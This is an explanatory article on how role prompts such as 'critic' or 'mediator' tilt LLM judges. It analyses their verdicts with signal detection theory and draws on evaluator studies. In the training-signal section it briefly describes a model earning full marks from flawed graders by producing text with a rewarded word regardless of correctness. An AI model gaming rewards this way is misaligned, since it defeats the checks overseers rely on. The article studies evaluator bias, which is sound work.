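# How assigned roles bias AI reviewers, critics and arbiters

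## The roles given to AI evaluators and the habits expected of them

Developers use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to evaluate work as well as produce it. They usually tell the model that it is a reviewer, critic, judge or mediator, and then give it the work. People associate these roles with certain habits, expecting a critic to find fault and a mediator to look for middle ground. If a model adopts the habit along with the role, its verdict will depend partly on the role, when it should depend on the evidence.

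Suppose a developer has a short function that correctly counts the digits of a whole number. The developer can give a model the function and its written requirement and ask only whether the code meets the requirement, yes or no. Or the developer can ask the model to review the code, explain any failure by pointing to particular lines, and write a corrected version. The verdict should be the same either way, because the function hasn't changed. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) compared these two ways of asking.

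Jin and Chen varied only the output they demanded, and in their longer prompt they addressed the model as a "senior software engineer specializing in code review and requirement conformance" before demanding anything. If the longer prompt produced more rejections, that alone would not show that the model was acting out the role of a fussy reviewer. They also caution that a richer prompt may imply different standards, for example that slow or untidy code counts as faulty. Most experiments on evaluator roles have some version of this problem, because the role is seldom the only thing that changes.

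### Models, prompts and roles

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it receives, which is called the prompt. Further training makes it follow instructions and hold a conversation. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, distinguish the user's prompt, which makes the immediate request, from system-level instructions, which persist across conversations and take priority. In their example, the developer's text, usually called the system prompt, tells the model to avoid content about real public figures, and a user then asks for a homework essay on Taylor Swift. A model that ranks the developer's instruction higher should refuse. Neumann and colleagues stress that the wording of a system prompt does not guarantee the behaviour it describes, so anyone who wants to know what a role does has to measure it.

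A role prompt is the part of the prompt that gives the model an identity. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) cite an analysis of 1,309 system prompts, over 90% of which contained role or identity instructions. They define a role's effect as the difference between the model's internal activity under the role prompt and its activity on the same question under its default prompt, which assigns no role. A role's effect on verdicts can be measured the same way, by comparing the verdicts given under the two prompts. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues also point out that two roles can share most of their knowledge and still differ in stance, as a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law do. Stance is what matters for evaluators. An author and a reviewer may know the same things about a paper, but people expect the reviewer to be harder to please.

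A role title is the bare name of a role, as in "you are a reviewer", while a stance instruction is an explicit order to lean one way, such as "be strict" or "assume there are flaws". Developers tend to use both in the same prompt. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, has a "Strict" persona that begins by calling the model "a highly critical academic reviewer" and ends with the order "If uncertain, lower the score." Its "Lenient" persona is a supportive teacher who gives partial credit. Low scores from the Strict persona would show that the model can follow orders, but they would tell us little about the effect of the word "reviewer" by itself. Other prompts hint at a stance without ordering it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the default persona of language models, includes a sample role for a moderator who "facilitates balanced and constructive discussions".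 The word "balanced" hints that the model should settle in the middle, but the description doesn't order it to.

### Judges, critics and arbiters at work

An LLM judge is a language model that scores, compares, accepts or rejects pieces of work. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists the common forms of output: a score, a choice between two candidates, a ranking, a multiple-choice selection, or a written critique. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Accuracy* that generative systems produce work far faster than people can check it, so organisations have a second model audit the first in areas such as code review, content moderation and compliance.

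A critic is a model whose task is to find and describe faults. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), for example, an "expert REVIEWER" monitors a customer-service agent, a model that looks up records, changes a database and writes to customers. After each step, the reviewer records PASS or MISSTEP, and for a misstep it adds one sentence on what was wrong and the correct action. These critiques are then used to train the agent. This reviewer can approve a step just by recording PASS, while some other critics must fill in a section reserved for faults.

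At AAAI-26, a large artificial intelligence conference, each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). The AI review's required format included detailed lists of strengths and weaknesses, but no score or recommendation. Agents4Science, a venue for papers with AI agents as primary authors, gave its AI reviewers more power. Three models scored each of 253 submissions from 1 to 6, and only the 79 papers averaging 4.0 or more went on to human experts (*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, 2026).

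Judges also supply training signals. Programmers can test code and mathematicians can check a final answer against a key, but there is no key for a good essay or a helpful reply. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a reward model or an LLM judge provides the supervision in such cases, and its scores serve as rewards for training another model.

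An arbiter decides between the positions of others, or combines them. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System*, simulate a conference in which several models review a paper, read each other's reviews and revise their own. Another model then plays the area chair, the senior researcher who weighs the reviews, and accepts or rejects the paper. Multi-agent debate, in which several model instances exchange arguments and revise their answers, often needs an arbiter too, as do simulated disputes. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), language models play both the quarrelling parties and the mediator. An area chair has the authority to decide, whereas a mediator, according to *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), should help the parties reach a resolution without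 imposing one.

### The role-stereotype prior

A role-stereotype prior is a bias in a model's verdicts towards the popular image of its assigned role. Like a prior in statistics, it is present before the model weighs the evidence. Suppose a model reads a hundred sound proofs with no role, then the same proofs as "a critic", with the rest of the prompt unchanged. If it reports more errors the second time, the role has moved its verdicts towards the popular image of a critic, and the extra reports are all mistakes because the proofs are sound.

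A role effect is a stereotype only if it shifts verdicts in the direction expected of the role. A title that made verdicts more erratic, or made a critic more generous, would produce a role effect but not a stereotype. The shift must also come from more than better attention. If a model called "critic" caught more real errors and reported no more false ones, it would be doing the job well.

An assigned role is evidence about a piece of work only to the extent that the role was chosen because of that work. An accountant called in to investigate fraud has some reason to expect fraud, and a model that reads "you are a bug finder" might reasonably infer that somebody suspects a bug. But if a pipeline sends all work, good or bad, to the same critic, the role is no evidence about any particular piece, and the model is wrong to expect more faults because of it.

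Four other things can produce the same pattern of verdicts.

**Stance instructions.** If a model is told to lower the score when uncertain and does so, it is following an instruction, which doesn't show that its role title biased it. To isolate the title's effect, an experimenter has to remove the instruction and keep the title. Adjectives in the title matter too, because "highly critical reviewer" partly tells the model how to judge.

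**Reaction to the output format.** Reviewers tend to list weaknesses when a form has a space for them, whatever their role. Jin and Chen argued in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) that a model required to explain and repair code comes to assume that the code has defects. Role and format are easy to confuse because both are given in the same text. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a survey of 407 system prompts, describes the system prompt as the layer that sets both the assistant's identity and its output format.

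**Reaction to earlier context.** A model's verdict can depend on text unrelated to its role. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), simulated users described a setback, such as a failed exam, caused by feedback that had let errors through. The model could save a note about the conversation, and it then assessed new work in a fresh session with that note loaded. With such notes, models asserted flaws in sound arguments far more often, even though nobody had assigned them the role of critic. Chen and colleagues kept the model in the role of independent quality-control reviewer and varied only the account of procedure attached to a recommendation. This could change how readily some models rejected the recommendation.

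Some models are harsh or generous whatever role the prompt gives them. If a model passes nearly everything both as a "supportive teacher" and with no role, its leniency is not evidence that the role had an effect. Only a run without the role can settle this. Experiments that compare a strict persona with a lenient one often lack such a run, but *SLMJury* includes a condition with no system prompt.

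### Two stereotypes and an opposite possibility

Huang and colleagues gave their simulated reviewers stereotyped personas. The "Critic" emphasises flaws, "often defaulting to skeptical evaluations". The "Harmonizer" seeks consensus and avoids "extreme judgments unless strongly justified". Because the reviewers were instructed to follow these descriptions strictly, the personas are better evidence of what designers expect from the roles than of how a title alone affects a model.

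The fault-finding critic errs by flagging faults that are absent or treating trivial ones as serious. This over-criticism is fairly easy to test for, because an experimenter can give the critic work known to be sound and count its complaints.

The compromising mediator errs by settling near the midpoint of the parties' positions, whatever the evidence supports. If one agent counts 12 errors in a document, another counts 20, and a careful check finds 20, an arbiter that answers 16 is wrong, even though it treated both agents equally. Meeting halfway may be fair when no fact settles the matter, as may happen when two neighbours disagree over how to share the cost of a fence. *Simulating Dispute Mediation* treats compromise, the search for middle ground through mutual concession, as one of several styles a disputant can adopt, not as the mediator's job. A fair test of the stereotype therefore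 needs questions with a right answer that lies away from the midpoint.

Considerable evidence also suggests that model evaluators err in the other direction, towards leniency. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, use the term "agreeableness bias" for judges that reliably confirm good work but often fail to reject bad work. They observed it in models that checked feedback on students' faulty programs. *OSReward* (2026) describes a similar leniency among judges of agents that operate a computer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, concludes that language-model graders lean towards accepting, though there are exceptions.

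If a model is too generous without a role, a critic's title that makes it more severe could bring its verdicts closer to the truth. A role that changes a verdict does not necessarily make it less accurate, because the effect on accuracy depends on how generous or severe the model was without the role.

### What the errors cost

When a reviewer rejects sound code, a developer has to read the complaint, look for a defect that does not exist and perhaps change a program that worked. Jin and Chen note that in an automated pipeline the verdict may trigger or block the next step, so the needless change can go ahead without anyone reading the complaint. With papers, the harm depends on how much power the reviewer has. An invented weakness in an AAAI-26 review wasted its readers' time, but they could overrule it. At Agents4Science, a sound paper that scored slightly too low never reached a human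 expert.

Wrongly accepted work is harder to notice than wrongly rejected work, because approval usually ends the inspection. If a critic marks a customer-service agent's mistaken database change as PASS, the agent continues working from a false record.

In training, an evaluator's errors can spread into the model that learns from it. In one common method the learning model writes several answers to the same question and the judge gives each a reward. The method then rates each answer against its group:

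advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers that score above their group's average (a positive advantage) more likely, and answers that score below it less likely. A judge that takes one point off every score does no harm, because the average also falls by a point. A harsh judge does more harm when verdicts are pass-or-fail. If it fails every answer in the group, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. The same happens when a generous judge passes them all. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tracks the share of such uniform groups as a measure of how useful a judge is for training.

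Errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones because the model being trained can learn the pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built graders that wrongly rewarded any answer containing a chosen word. A model trained on such rewards can earn full marks by producing the kind of text in which the word occurs, whether or not its calculations are right. By the same logic, a critic that marked down every answer without a caveat would teach the model to add caveats.

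## How to tell a severe evaluator from a perceptive one

When a model flags more work after it receives a critic's title, it may have become better at detecting faults, or it may just need less evidence to flag one. Signal detection theory distinguishes between the two. Engineers developed it in the early 1950s to study how radar operators decided whether a faint blip was an aircraft, and psychologists soon applied it to human perception. To use it on an evaluator, an experimenter needs some items known to be faulty and some known to be sound. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty items that the evaluator flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items that it flags.

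### Why a single number misleads

If the experimenter counts only the faults found, an evaluator that flags everything gets a perfect score without reading anything. An evaluator that approves everything can also score well on accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. If nine programs in ten are sound, it is right 90% of the time.

A fall in accuracy also doesn't show whether an evaluator is accepting more wrong answers or rejecting more correct ones, and these errors need opposite corrections. In *SLMJury*, the "Lenient" persona lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 10%, because the model began to accept wrong solutions that had plausible reasoning. The "Strict" persona lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by about 12%, because the model second-guessed its correct verdicts and rejected sound solutions.

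Similar accuracy can also hide opposite tendencies. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that had to decide when to call a software tool. Their accuracy, averaged over cases where a call was right and cases where it was wrong, was 65% for gemma-2-9b and 64% for Phi-3.5-mini. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

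### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory supposes that the evaluator's overall impression of how faulty an item looks can be expressed as a single number, x. The values of x form one bell curve for sound work and another for faulty work. The curves overlap because sound work sometimes looks bad and faulty work sometimes looks fine. The evaluator flags an item whenever x is above some threshold.

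In the simplest version, the two curves have the same width, and x is measured in standard deviations of either curve, with zero halfway between the peaks. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the peaks, and the criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. At c = 0 the evaluator favors neither verdict. If c is negative, it flags work that looks slightly more sound than faulty.

Nobody can observe x, but H and F are enough to work out d' and c. This takes the function z, which converts a share into a position on a bell curve: z(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of the curve lies. Half the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.5) = 0. Similarly, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. The faulty items' curve peaks at d'/2, and H is the share of it above the threshold, so z(H) = d'/2 − c. The sound items' curve peaks at −d'/2, so z(F) = −d'/2 − c.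 Subtracting one equation from the other gives d', and adding them gives c:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

An evaluator that only becomes more severe catches more faults but also raises more false alarms, while one that becomes more perceptive can catch more faults and raise fewer false alarms.

Chen and colleagues applied these formulas to their quality-control reviewers. Accuracy across all the models was 0.80 when the recommendation came with no account of procedure and 0.70 when it came with a detailed one. The hit rate stayed at 99% or above, but the false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. Sensitivity did not fall (2.42 without the account, 2.66 with it), while the criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.59. The models could still distinguish good recommendations from bad ones, but they rejected on weaker grounds.

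### A worked example

Jin and Chen published false-negative and false-positive rates for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, each with a correct and a buggy solution. They count a verdict as positive when the model says the code meets its requirement, so their "false negative" is a rejected correct program and their "false positive" is an accepted buggy one. When the task is to detect faults, a positive verdict is one that flags a fault, so these errors are a false alarm and a miss, respectively.

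When asked only whether the code met the requirement, Claude accepted 2.44% of the buggy programs and rejected 26.2% of the correct ones. So H = 0.976 and F = 0.262, which give z(H) = 1.97 and z(F) = −0.64. Sensitivity is 1.97 + 0.64 = 2.61, and the criterion is −(1.97 − 0.64)/2, or about −0.67. The table also includes results for the longer prompt, which required an explanation and a fix for any failure.

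| | Plain question | Explanation and fix required |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.976 | 0.994 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 0.262 | 0.360 |
| Sensitivity, d' | 2.61 | 2.86 |
| Criterion, c | −0.67 | −1.07 |
| Accuracy if half the programs are faulty | 86% | 82% |
| Share of flags that are right if 10% are faulty | 29% | 23% |

Judged by accuracy, the longer prompt appears to have made Claude a worse reviewer, but judged by d', Claude appears to have been at least as good and to have become more severe. The effect on a developer depends on how common bugs are. In a batch of 1,000 programs, 100 of them buggy, the plain question produces about 98 correct flags and 236 false alarms, while the longer prompt produces about 99 and 324. With the longer prompt, the developer would investigate 88 more false alarms to catch roughly two more bugs.

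The rise in d' is weak evidence of better judgement. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the hit rate rose because Claude accepted one buggy program instead of four. If we treat the answers as independent, the standard error of the change in d' is about 0.43, which is larger than the change itself. The change in c is about 0.41 with a standard error of about 0.22, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Claude was also severe under the plain question, so the demand for a fix can explain only part of its severity.

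Rates of exactly 0 or 1 are also a problem because z is infinite there. GPT-4o, for example, accepted none of the buggy HumanEval programs once it had to explain its verdicts. Chen and colleagues applied the usual remedy, the log-linear correction, which adds half a flag to the count and one item to the total. A perfect 164 out of 164 becomes 164.5 out of 165, which gives a z of about 2.74. The d' of any evaluator that catches nearly everything therefore depends partly on this convention.

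### When severity is the right policy

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds that an item is faulty:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the item is faulty than if it is sound. Suppose one program in ten is buggy, so the prior odds of a bug are 1 to 9. A reviewer then notices an odd-looking loop that is three times as common in buggy programs as in correct ones. That likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 9, which is a 25% probability of a bug.

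Whether to flag the program at 25% depends on what the errors cost. Flagging risks a false alarm, which is a mistake only if the program is sound, and approving risks a miss, which is a mistake only if it is faulty. The expected cost is lower with a flag whenever

likelihood ratio > [P(sound) ÷ P(faulty)] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

A severe evaluator can be the right one when missing a bug is much worse than raising a false alarm. If one program in ten is buggy and the two errors are equally bad, a reviewer should flag a program only when the evidence favours a bug by more than 9 to 1. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, any evidence that favours a bug is enough. If a miss is fifty times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.18 to 1, and the reviewer should flag even some programs whose evidence leans towards soundness.

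*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021), a guide for researchers on mood and anxiety disorders, gives the best criterion, c, as the natural logarithm of this threshold, divided by d'. A more sensitive evaluator should therefore stay closer to neutral, because in most cases its evidence is good enough to outweigh the prior odds and how bad each kind of error would be.

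The same relation shows how much worse a missed bug would have to be than a false alarm to justify an observed threshold. Claude's verdicts correspond to a threshold of about 0.18 under the plain question and about 0.05 under the longer prompt. If one program in ten is buggy, the first threshold suits a developer who considers a missed bug about 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and the second suits one who considers it nearly 200 times as bad. The second ratio might be sensible for pacemaker software but would be hard to justify for a spreadsheet macro.

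Chen and colleagues did a similar calculation for an equal mix of right and wrong recommendations. The severity that came with a detailed account was worthwhile only if a miss was about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. If only one recommendation in ten were wrong and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be about 135 times as harmful. A benchmark with equal numbers of sound and faulty items can therefore make a severe evaluator look far more useful than it would be on ordinary work.

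Calling a model a critic might make it behave as if faults were more common, or as if missing one were worse. Under the formula, either change lowers the threshold for reporting a fault, so the verdicts alone can't show which one occurred. Also asking the model for the probability of a fault might help, because that probability should depend on how common faults are and not on how bad it is to miss one.

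### How well the theory fits language models

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the theory on three small models: Mistral-7B-Instruct and two versions of Llama-3-8B, one with instruction tuning and one without. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, for 168,000 trials in all. The signal was a correct answer, and the evidence was the average log-probability the model gave the words of its own answer. The study therefore measured whether a model's confidence tracked its correctness, which is related to judging someone else's work but is a different task.

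Temperature shifted both the criterion and sensitivity, although Cacioli had preregistered a prediction that it would shift only the criterion, as a change in rewards is supposed to do with human observers. Sensitivity rose with temperature even as the answers got worse. On one set of questions, the base version of Llama fell from 59% correct to 34%. Temperature changes a model's answers as well as its confidence in them, so the models were not judging the same items throughout. A role experiment can avoid this by giving the evaluator the same work under every role, although the role may still change what the model writes before its verdict.

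The data also violated the assumption of equal widths, because the evidence for correct answers was more spread out than the evidence for wrong ones in all 42 conditions. If the same is true of evidence of faults, moving the threshold alone will change z(H) − z(F), and an evaluator that has only become more severe will seem to have gained or lost skill. Asking for a confidence rating with every verdict can reveal unequal widths, since each confidence level acts as an extra threshold and gives another pair of H and F. When z(H) is plotted against z(F), equal widths produce a line with a slope of 1, but Cacioli's slopes ran from 0.52 to 0.84.

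Two exploratory results bear more directly on evaluator roles. The tuned and untuned versions of Llama differed by only 0.06 in sensitivity but by 0.48 in criterion, which suggests that instruction tuning mostly changed how readily the model committed to an answer. System prompts that called for liberal or conservative answering had a less clean effect. The conservative prompt moved the criterion by at most 0.11, lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25, and made the tuned Llama refuse about a tenth of the questions. Telling a model to be careful may therefore impair its judgement without moving its threshold much.

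These results come from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the automatic scoring missed about 30% of the correct answers in a human spot-check. Log-probability rises with fluent wording as well as truth. The models often gave their own wrong answers a higher probability than the answer key's correct ones.

Dong and colleagues changed almost nothing but the criterion, though they did it by altering the model rather than the prompt. They added a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity, then trained the original model to imitate the altered copy. In four models from three developers, the criterion moved with no significant change in sensitivity. Accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in those that had been too ready to act.

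### An experiment that would isolate the role

An experimenter could isolate the effect of a role title by crossing it with the stance instruction and the true quality of the work. The title would be absent, "critic" or "reviewer", and the stance instruction would be absent, "be strict" or "be lenient". Every combination would use the same sound and faulty items, evidence and output format. The title's own effect is the change in d' and c between "critic" and no title when there is no stance instruction. If the title evokes a fault-finding stereotype, c should become more negative with little gain in d'. The "be strict" conditions would show whether the title adds anything to an explicit instruction.

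*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) tested two standards for labelling answers (faithfulness to a reference text and factual correctness), each with both a terse and a structured prompt. Changing the standard altered 30 to 34% of the labels, while changing the structure altered 4 to 10%. If the standard and structure had always changed together, the experiment could not have separated their effects.

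Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, come close to the ideal in other respects. They studied earlier context, not role titles, but their precautions apply to both. Models checked 929 faulty mathematical solutions and up to 929 correct ones. Before the request, the model saw either a finished audit and repair of a different problem or unrelated text of the same length. Automated tests confirmed that the request itself was byte-for-byte identical in every condition. A role experiment could use a title with no critical associations, such as "librarian", as its control in place of the unrelated text.

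The model's answers need as much care as its prompts. Mazaheri and Mazaheri sampled eight answers per item on the sound arm, because a model's single most likely answer may stay the same when its tendency to flag shifts by a few points. They also read 50 false alarms by hand and found that 41 were plainly wrong, eight were defensible under a stricter reading, and one pointed to a probable mistake in the answer key. Without such a check, an experimenter might count a critic's real discoveries as over-criticism.

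The wording of the prompt needs to vary too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared an "impartial judge" prompt with one for a "fair and unbiased evaluator", which also asked for step-by-step work. The two prompts produced the same majority verdict in only 15 of 20 cases. If a test uses only one wording, a difference between "critic" and no title could easily be due to that wording. Mazaheri and Mazaheri used five wordings and found more than once that the one they had chosen in advance was unrepresentative.

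Some wordings should reverse the question. A reviewer asked "Does the code meet the requirement?" flags a fault by answering No, so a model that simply prefers the word No will look severe. Dong and colleagues tested for this by also asking whether using a tool was a mistake. In 4 of the 16 models, a preference for No accounted for nearly all of the apparent reluctance to act. The other 12 remained reluctant after correction for this preference.

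Finally, the experiment needs enough items to detect a change in skill. In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's data, the criterion moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations of model and wording, and the shift remained significant after correction for multiple testing in 13. No change in d' did. This doesn't prove that skill stayed the same, because a change in d' is harder to detect. d' is the difference between two z-scores, while c is half their sum with the sign reversed. With independent sets of sound and faulty items, the standard error of a change in d' is therefore twice that of a change in c, and measuring d' as precisely as c takes about four times as many items.

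### Scores instead of verdicts

Many judges give a score, so there are no hits and false alarms to count. A judge that becomes more severe then gives lower scores on average, while one that loses skill ranks the work less accurately. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) and Spearman's rank correlation help to separate these effects. RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference between the judge's scores and reference scores, which usually come from people. Spearman's correlation compares only the order. Taking one point off every score changes the RMSE but not the rank correlation.

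Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) report both statistics in *Beyond Consensus: Downward Bias and Role Asymmetry in Multi-Agent LLM Judges* (not to be confused with the *Beyond Consensus* of Jain and colleagues). Six models scored 600 Korean essays from 1 to 5. When a strict scoring prompt replaced the ordinary one, the average score fell from 3.35 to 2.73, compared with a human average of 3.49. The RMSE rose from 0.644 to 0.973, but the rank correlation barely changed, from 0.504 to 0.499.

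The squared RMSE equals the square of the average shift plus the variance of the remaining errors. That is about 0.02 + 0.40 for the ordinary prompt and 0.57 + 0.38 for the strict one. The split is approximate because the figures are averages over six models, but nearly all the added error comes from the lower average score. The judges ranked the essays about as well under the strict prompt as under the ordinary one. Since the prompt told them to be strict, their lower scores reflect the instruction rather than a stereotype.

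On news summaries, the same change lowered the average from 3.94 to 3.67. This may understate the effect, because the ordinary prompt there already specified a "strict and consistent evaluator".

A rank correlation can miss severity entirely. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and the most generous model differed by 219 points on average. That difference matters little to someone using one judge throughout to find the best essay, but it matters a great deal when there is a fixed pass mark, such as the average of 4.0 at which Agents4Science sent papers on to human experts.

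The average and the ranking are not enough to identify an arbiter that splits the difference, because its error depends on the parties' positions.

When several judges score the same work, a many-facet Rasch model can estimate both the judges' severity and the quality of the work. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one to 17 language models that rated news summaries. In its usual form, the log-odds of one score over the next lower score equal the quality of the summary, minus the severity of the judge, minus the difficulty of the dimension (fluency, say), minus a term for that step on the scale. Each judge has a single severity for all the work it scores. If the role of critic made a language model harsher only towards mediocre work, its estimated severity would average that effect over all the work it scored.

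## Where a role's tilt could come from

A model that flags more work after a developer adds "you are a critic" to its prompt may be imitating the way critics write, or obeying an instruction to be harsh that came with the title. The title may instead have displaced the agreeable manner that developers train into chatbots, making the model less generous without making it act like a critic. The model may also hold opinions about the subject and mark down work that contradicts them, whatever its role. These explanations predict different results, but few experiments so far can distinguish between them.

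### Imitating people in the role

Language models learn from text that includes film reviews, referee reports and courtroom dramas, and critics in such text complain a lot. A model that continues text plausibly should therefore make a critic complain. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) develops the general idea by comparing a chatbot to an improvising actor. The chatbot maintains a probability distribution over the characters that fit the conversation so far, and narrows it as the conversation goes on. On this account, the word "critic" makes fault-finding characters more probable before the model has read any of the work.

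*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, when it first learns to predict text. Post-training, which turns the predictor into a product, then elicits and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. The implications for evaluators are unclear. The Assistant might play a critic while keeping its own standards, or a fault-finding character might replace it.

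If the tilt comes from imitation, a role's title alone should be enough to shift verdicts, and the shift should match the popular image of that role. "Critic" should lower scores more than "reviewer" does, and "mediator" should pull answers towards the midpoint. Other stereotyped habits, such as a curt tone, should appear too.

Evidence on whether job titles give models traits that the prompt didn't request is limited. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025), language models wrote essays, social media posts and chat messages under assigned personas, and another language model classified the writer on traits such as extrovert or introvert and agreeable or antagonistic. Stereotypes were one of several factors that affected how consistent a persona was. However, the writing and classifying models may have learned the same stereotypes about economists.

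Earlier persona studies measured how well models answered questions, not how they judged work. Salewski and colleagues (2023) found that models did better on a subject when they played an expert in it than when they played an expert in something else. Gupta and colleagues (2024) gave models personas that named a race, a religion or a disability. Some of these personas lowered accuracy on reasoning problems, even though the same models rejected the stereotypes when asked directly. Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried 162 personas on factual questions and found no overall gain over using none. The models in all three studies are now several generations old. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) made a finer change, replacing the word "expert" in its prompt with "top" or "amateur", or deleting it. An experiment on evaluators would need the same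 kind of one-word change, but this paper also tested only question answering.

Other researchers looked for personas in a model's internal activity, which at any point is a long list of numbers. Adding a fixed list to it moves the activity in a fixed direction. In 2025, researchers working on "persona vectors" found such directions for character traits and used them to detect a trait before it showed in the output, or to suppress it. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues extracted directions for six occupations from two small models. The directions were stable enough that every extraction lay closest to the average for its own role, even for roles as similar as the mergers lawyer and the corporate law professor.

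Having a distinct representation of a role did not guarantee that a model would behave distinctly. Adding a role's direction to the model's activity raised the share of answers fully in role by up to 22.8 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B, but by no more than 7.0 in Llama-3.1-8B, where it did about 20 points worse than an ordinary role prompt. Finding a "critic" direction in a model would therefore not show that the title changes the model's verdicts. The role prompts also described each occupation's habits and ways of reasoning, so the directions reflect more than the title alone.

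### Obeying an order to be strict or lenient

If a role's tilt comes from obedience to instructions, a title alone should have little effect. Verdicts should follow the instructions in the prompt, so a model told to be a "lenient critic" should be lenient.

*SLMJury* shows how far explicit orders can move a judge. It tested five small models without a persona and with each of six: Strict, Lenient, an industry professional, a logic-focused evaluator, a safety auditor and a judge of helpfulness. Each judge saw a question, the correct answer and a student model's solution, then decided whether the student's final answer was correct. It either gave a one-word verdict or reasoned first. Each combination of judge, persona and output length produced 64,824 verdicts on mathematics, science and general reasoning problems.

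| Judge and output | No persona | Strict | Lenient | Range across six personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, one word | 89.51% | 89.38% | 89.40% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoned | 87.93% | 87.75% | 88.01% | 0.49 |
| Phi-4, one word | 89.55% | 89.80% | 89.33% | 0.55 |
| Phi-4, reasoned | 87.17% | 87.26% | 85.90% | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-4B, one word | 87.56% | 89.02% | 89.71% | 1.39 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoned | 87.81% | 87.71% | 87.79% | 0.30 |
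| Phi-4-mini-Instruct, one word | 88.22% | 86.86% | 86.93% | 1.06 |
| Phi-4-mini-Instruct, reasoned | 87.61% | 75.70% | 86.51% | 11.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one word | 86.79% | 86.67% | 76.59% | 10.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoned | 83.70% | 78.34% | 81.26% | 6.15 |

*SLMJury* reports that its top judges varied by no more than 0.55 points across personas, but that holds only for one-word verdicts, since Phi-4 varied by 1.36 points when it reasoned first. Weaker judges varied much more, with the largest drops occurring when Llama-3.1-8B accepted wrong answers under the Lenient persona and Phi-4-mini doubted correct ones under the Strict persona. *SLMJury* suggests that longer reasoning gives a persona more opportunity to influence the verdict. The results for Phi-4 and Phi-4-mini fit that explanation, but reasoning reduced the variation for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B.

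These drops seem to come from judges obeying their persona. The task prompt told judges to consider only the final answer and ignore the student's reasoning, while the Strict persona told them to penalize vagueness and missing steps. A judge that rejects a correct answer because the reasoning is vague or incomplete has followed the persona over the task prompt. The result mainly shows which of two conflicting instructions the judges followed.

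Some of the effect may not depend on the persona's content. Qwen3-4B's one-word verdicts became more accurate under all six personas, strict and lenient alike, while Phi-4-mini's became less accurate under all six. Having a system prompt at all may have mattered more than its content. A neutral prompt of similar length would have tested this.

The judges were also given the correct answer and only had to compare two answers, which leaves a persona little room to influence the verdict. The stability of the best judges may not carry over to essays, research papers or code without tests. Because the study reports accuracy, a rise in false alarms could have offset a fall in misses without showing up in the table.

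*SLMJury* also had judges debate. Three judges gave independent verdicts, read each other's reasoning, looked for errors, and defended or revised their positions for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority won. No debate did as well as its strongest member alone. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.04%, versus 87.81% for a single copy, and the best mixed panel scored 84.52%, 3.29 points below its best member. Voting without discussion made little difference. Ten three-judge panels drawn from the five best judges scored between 88.82% and 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. *SLMJury* attributes the debates' losses to confident wrong verdicts that persuaded judges who had been right. The prompts did not assign any debater the role of critic or advocate, so assigned roles cannot explain the losses.

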